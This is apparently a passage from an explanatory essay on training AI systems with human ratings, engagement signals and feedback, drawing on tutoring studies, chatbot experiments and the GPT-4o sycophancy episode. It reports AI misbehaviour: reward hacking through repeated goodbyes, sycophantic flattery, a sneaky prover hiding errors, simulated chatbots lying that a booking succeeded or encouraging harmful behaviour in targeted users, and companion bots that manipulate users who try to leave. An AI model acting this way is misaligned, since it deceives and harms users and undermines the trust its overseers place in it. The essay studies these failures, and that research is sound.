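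Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and suggest that a second model could reduce it by rewriting the first model's solutions for people. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

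The game needs problems with known answers, and it measures whether someone can check a solution, not whether they learn from it. A reader could confirm every line and still not know how to start the next problem.

### AI tutors that measured both

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) measured both how much people felt they had learned and how much they had learned according to a test. In the study, 400 adults practiced writing equations about fences. In one problem, a yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants either saw the correct equation alone, saw it with a standard explanation, saw the same with an AI-written account of their own mistake, or chatted with an AI tutor. The tutor asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if the participant hadn't found it after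 six replies from the tutor.

The three groups that got more than the bare equation rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective and felt 0.33 standard deviations better prepared. Their test scores were not reliably higher, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Explaining each person's own mistake did not reliably change the ratings or the scores.

Participants who got the guiding questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. They also felt better prepared, by 0.52, and less frustrated, by 0.39. But the test result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and they had no advantage on two other kinds of problem. Their sessions also took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the explanation groups, which might have caught up if they had spent the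 extra time on more problems.

Harder work therefore doesn't have to feel worse. With the tutor's help, participants corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes themselves, so their effort usually succeeded. Many of the physics students interviewed at Harvard had worried that their mistakes would go uncorrected.

The choice of test also matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM, whose advantage appeared only when students faced new problems. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), participants rated the performance of AI explanations 0.96 standard deviations above a teacher's, but the comparison relied on questionnaires, so it doesn't show which explanations taught them more. How students feel and how well they do can also improve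 together. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) cites a trial in which AI feedback raised both the motivation of high-school students learning English and the scores of their revised essays.

### Counting clarity only when the reader has learned

A developer could combine the two measures by counting a reader's clarity rating only if the reader then passes a transfer question, a new problem that needs the same idea:

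reward = clarity rating if the reader passes, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose readers rate three explanations from 1 to 7, and those who pass give the same average rating as those who fail.

| Explanation | Average clarity | Readers who pass | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, but skips the hard step | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Includes the hard step, with an example | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Complete, but hard going | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |

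A reward for clarity alone would favor the first explanation, and a reward for passing alone would favor the third. The combined reward favors the second. It gives no credit for an explanation that convinces readers but teaches them nothing, and it still rewards clear writing.

But the formula weighs clarity against learning arbitrarily. An explanation rated 7 with a 50% pass rate ties with one rated 5 that has a 70% pass rate, since both average 3.5. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the first would score higher, 3.0 to 2.8, even though the explanations were the same. A developer could avoid this by comparing pass rates first, then using clarity to choose between explanations with similar pass rates.

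Testing also takes many readers and a lot of time. If 70% pass after one explanation and 60% after another, a developer needs about 360 readers for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per reader, the test takes 120 hours of readers' time. The same people can't test both explanations, because the first would help them with the second. Developers also have to exclude readers who already know the subject, and Asher and colleagues turned away 470 people for this reason. The questions need to change regularly, or the system could learn to give away the answers.

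A small model could take the test in place of people, much as the verifier stood in for human checkers. But the model might already know the subject, or it might find different things hard than people do, as the Wordle solver did.

Kirchner and colleagues tried a similarly structured reward, which gave the helpful prover the verifier's score for a correct solution and a fixed penalty for an incorrect one. It worked less well than a version that also penalized correct solutions with below-average scores. The team suspects that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes. A system without a sneaky prover wouldn't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence of how the combined reward would do with real readers.

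### The pleasure of understanding

A reader can pass the test and give full marks for clarity without having enjoyed the explanation. One child may learn to divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, find the rule clear, and get the next problem right. Another may suddenly see that 3 ÷ ½ is the number of halves that fit into three. An AI could earn the same reward for teaching either child, although only the second had the pleasure of seeing why the answer is 6.

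Developers could ask about this pleasure separately, but it doesn't prove understanding either. The *‘illusion-of-depth bias’ directory* on Gwern's website lists two studies by Laukkonen and colleagues. The 2021 study found that "aha" moments predict correct solutions, but the 2020 study found that artificially induced ones make facts feel true. A system rewarded for "aha" moments could therefore learn to produce them without giving users any insight.

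The feeling of understanding still matters, because readers who feel lost often stop. Asher and colleagues cite several studies in which students using educational software abandoned assignments after making mistakes. Suppose half the people who start a difficult explanation finish it, and 75% of those who finish pass the test, which is 37.5% of everyone who started. If 90% finish an easier explanation and 60% of them pass, the total is 54%. A developer who tests only the people who finish would wrongly choose the difficult explanation. Counting everyone who gives up as a failure would fix this, but only if readers are free to leave, and paid study participants usually aren't.

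Teachers can also change how effort feels. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active classes can feel worse than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt more positive about how well active classes worked, though there was no comparison group. An AI tutor could likewise tell a reader that the next step is hard for most people.

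In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty compare a class that only feels effective to a medical treatment that only makes patients feel cured. The comparison is fair for a physics course, where students need to solve problems afterwards. But someone reading about black holes for pleasure won't be tested, and may reasonably prefer a true explanation they enjoy to one that would get them a higher score.

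## Learning from clicks, ratings and time spent

Researchers have to recruit people to judge a system, but a company whose game or chatbot is already in use gets reactions from its customers every day. Some are deliberate, such as a thumbs up or a request for a different answer. Others come from ordinary use, such as how long a conversation lasts and whether the person comes back the next day. The company can also run an A/B test, in which it randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the reactions of the two groups.

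Users who react to a result are using the product for their own purposes, unlike paid raters who glance at pairs of pictures. But most users never press a feedback button, and a log of their behavior doesn't show the reasons for it.

### From a heart to a model update

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on one signal, the heart that users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds.

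Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The team collected a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts. At that rate, it would take about 100 million replies to get that many hearts. The team then trained a small language model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They trained it on single replies, not pairs, and counted every reply without a heart as a failure, although many users who like a reply presumably never react to it.

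The team checked this reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

Next, the team trained a much larger model on separate scores for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model wrote four replies to a prompt, a program picked the best one by the score for that type of prompt, and training made similar replies more likely. The usual penalty limited how far the model could drift. Finally, the team tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

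| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is less certain. Its range is about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages from the same user as independent.

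The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The "bye" column shows reward hacking. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't said they were leaving.

### Longer conversations and return visits

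Training on conversation length creates the opposite incentive. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment using logs from Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on 50 million partial conversations but didn't retrain the chatbot. It wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

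One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Each served a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table compares these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
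|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The return figures are each uncertain by about 4.5 points, but they suggest that conversation length is a poor guide even to a company's commercial goal. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that users of the chatbot Zo who had very long conversations had fewer conversations overall. That result is only a correlation, and some of those users may have satisfied their curiosity in one sitting.

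Conversation length also depends on more than the replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. Star ratings had a different weakness, since 84% were the top score of four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars increased it by 9.8%. The ratings were therefore more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding the best ones.

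### Rewards from old posts

A developer can't publish every draft a model writes during training and wait for reactions. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) instead uses existing posts on the social network Bluesky to estimate how well a draft would do. It scores each existing post as 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes, then subtracts the average score of its author's recent posts. A post with 2 reposts, 3 replies and 10 likes scores 40. Its adjusted score is +30 if the author's recent posts average 10, and −60 if they average 100.

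The program rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, then compares each new draft with all the old posts:

reward = the highest value of (similarity to an old post × that post's score).

If a draft has a similarity of 0.8 to a post that scored 0.9, and 0.95 to one that scored 0.3, its reward is 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), from the first post. A near-copy of the most successful post would get almost the maximum reward, although readers might be tired of that post by then.

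Real users supplied only the reactions to the old posts. Krishnan and Evans report no test in which Bluesky users saw the model's own posts, and they used just six prompts to compare the model before and after training. The experiment shows that a program can turn old engagement data into a reward, but not that the resulting posts would attract more readers. In one run, the model also stopped producing varied drafts after about 100 steps, and all eight drafts for a prompt became the same article title followed by a link.

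### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving user ratings happened at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

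The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Since several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the formal launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other signals, so they partly relied on the same kind of feedback used in training.

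OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when A/B results look good. One case doesn't show how often testers' unease would turn out to be a false alarm. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

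### When users approve of harmful replies

Earlier simulations had shown that training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

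In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2% gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. The researchers designed the 2% to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but not how common they are.

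In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers had a language model label more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations in which the chatbot might distort their beliefs or take over their moral judgments or decisions. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's guidance in ways they often regretted. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations low ratings mainly when they notice the harm.

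Other kinds of feedback can offset the bias in users' thumbs up, so raw ratings don't have to determine the result of training. The same researchers tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from up to 32, didn't substantially raise the share of replies that took over the user's judgment, but it didn't substantially lower it either.

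### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue or repeat it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone while enjoying it less and less. Time spent can reflect either liking or wanting.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 2,028 UK adults were assigned to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some got a version that acted like a friend, with humor and claims of feelings, and others got a more formal one. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Training on first-session ratings would therefore overstate the long-term appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

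Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, as a measure of wanting. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Sadness and liking rose or fell together for 63% of participants, so wanting is often a reasonable guide to liking, but for 23% sadness rose while liking fell. The schedule set how often people talked to the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show who would have kept returning by choice.

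A product can also hold people's attention by annoying them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative chatbot replies to users who said goodbye. All five kinds led people to stay longer and write more than a control reply did. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words, though not the extra time. A log that only counts messages would record a user's angry message as engagement.

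### The people who leave

Ratings inside a product come only from people who are still using it. Suppose 1,000 people try a game. Of these, 200 would rate it 9 out of 10 and 800 would rate it 3, for an average of 4.2. A month later, 180 of the fans and 80 of the others are still playing, and a survey of them gives an average of 7.2. If an update then drives away the 80 unhappy players, the average rises to 9, although the update made nobody happier.

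The same problem affects feedback on advice. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone who regrets following a chatbot's suggestion may never return to say so. The rate of return visits does fall when people leave, but it doesn't show whether they left because the product was dull or because it had solved their problem.

### Possible repairs

**Delayed surveys** let a company ask people about a product after the novelty has worn off and they have seen the results of any advice. To include people who have left, the company has to select the sample at sign-up. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions takes about 1,570 answers per version, or 15,700 invitations if one person in ten replies. A large company could send that many, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

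One survey answer a month later also covers hundreds of replies, so it can't show which of them to make more likely. Han and colleagues similarly warn that very long-term signals such as return visits are hard to predict from individual replies. Delayed surveys are therefore better for choosing between finished versions of a model than for scoring each reply in training. An open-ended question about what went wrong would also help. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that can get the same low score for suggesting finance books to a fantasy fan as for suggesting fantasy books the fan has already read, although the two mistakes need different corrections.

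**Asking whether time was well spent** separates long use from worthwhile use. Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on version A and consider half of it well spent, but spend 25 minutes on version B and consider 90% well spent. B has more good minutes, 22.5 to A's 20. But version C, with 60 minutes of which 40% are well spent, would rank first with 24, even though most of the time is wasted. Subtracting the wasted minutes from the good ones corrects this, giving 0 for A, 20 for B and −12 for C. The answers still have the usual distortions of questionnaires, and people may give them before discovering that the advice they got was bad.

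**Holdout groups** are randomly chosen users who don't get a series of updates. Comparing them with other users can reveal damage that is too gradual for an ordinary A/B test to detect. If each of 20 updates lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations, detecting the effect of one update takes about 157,000 answers per group. If the effects add up to 0.2, detecting the total takes only about 390. But the holdout users miss real improvements for months. The company also has to measure something other than the signal it trained on, or the comparison will only confirm that people now spend more time on the product.

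**Limits on what training may optimize** prevent a gain on one signal from making up for a loss on another. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply is already helpful enough, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies a similar condition to Pinterest's recommender, rewarding a recommendation only if the user engages with it and it opens up a new use of the site. Recommendations that only repeat how someone already uses the site earn no reward, although the reward still measures engagement rather than enjoyment.

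Limits can also replace one problem with another. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. This also avoided the bad ratings, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

### When behavior is better evidence than an answer

Defenders of behavioral data can reply that behavior is harder to fake than questionnaire answers. A polite player might praise a dull game but is unlikely to play it every evening. People gave top marks to 84% of the Chai replies they rated, and the men interviewed in Bangalore praised a phone to please its supposed developer.

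The argument is strongest when the behavior takes time or effort and is optional. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so their choice supports what they said. The unpaid minutes that people spent on Flappy Bird are similar evidence. Giving a heart takes only a tap, so it is much weaker evidence.

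Even behavior that takes users time or effort becomes a less reliable sign of quality once a system can produce it by other means. A chatbot can keep someone ten minutes longer by manipulating them when they say goodbye as easily as by offering good conversation. Developers can reduce this risk by training on some signals and keeping others, such as voluntary return visits or delayed surveys, only for checking the result. If a chatbot trained on heart reactions gets more hearts but fewer people choose to return, something has probably gone wrong. Return visits stop being an independent check if the developer adds them to the reward.
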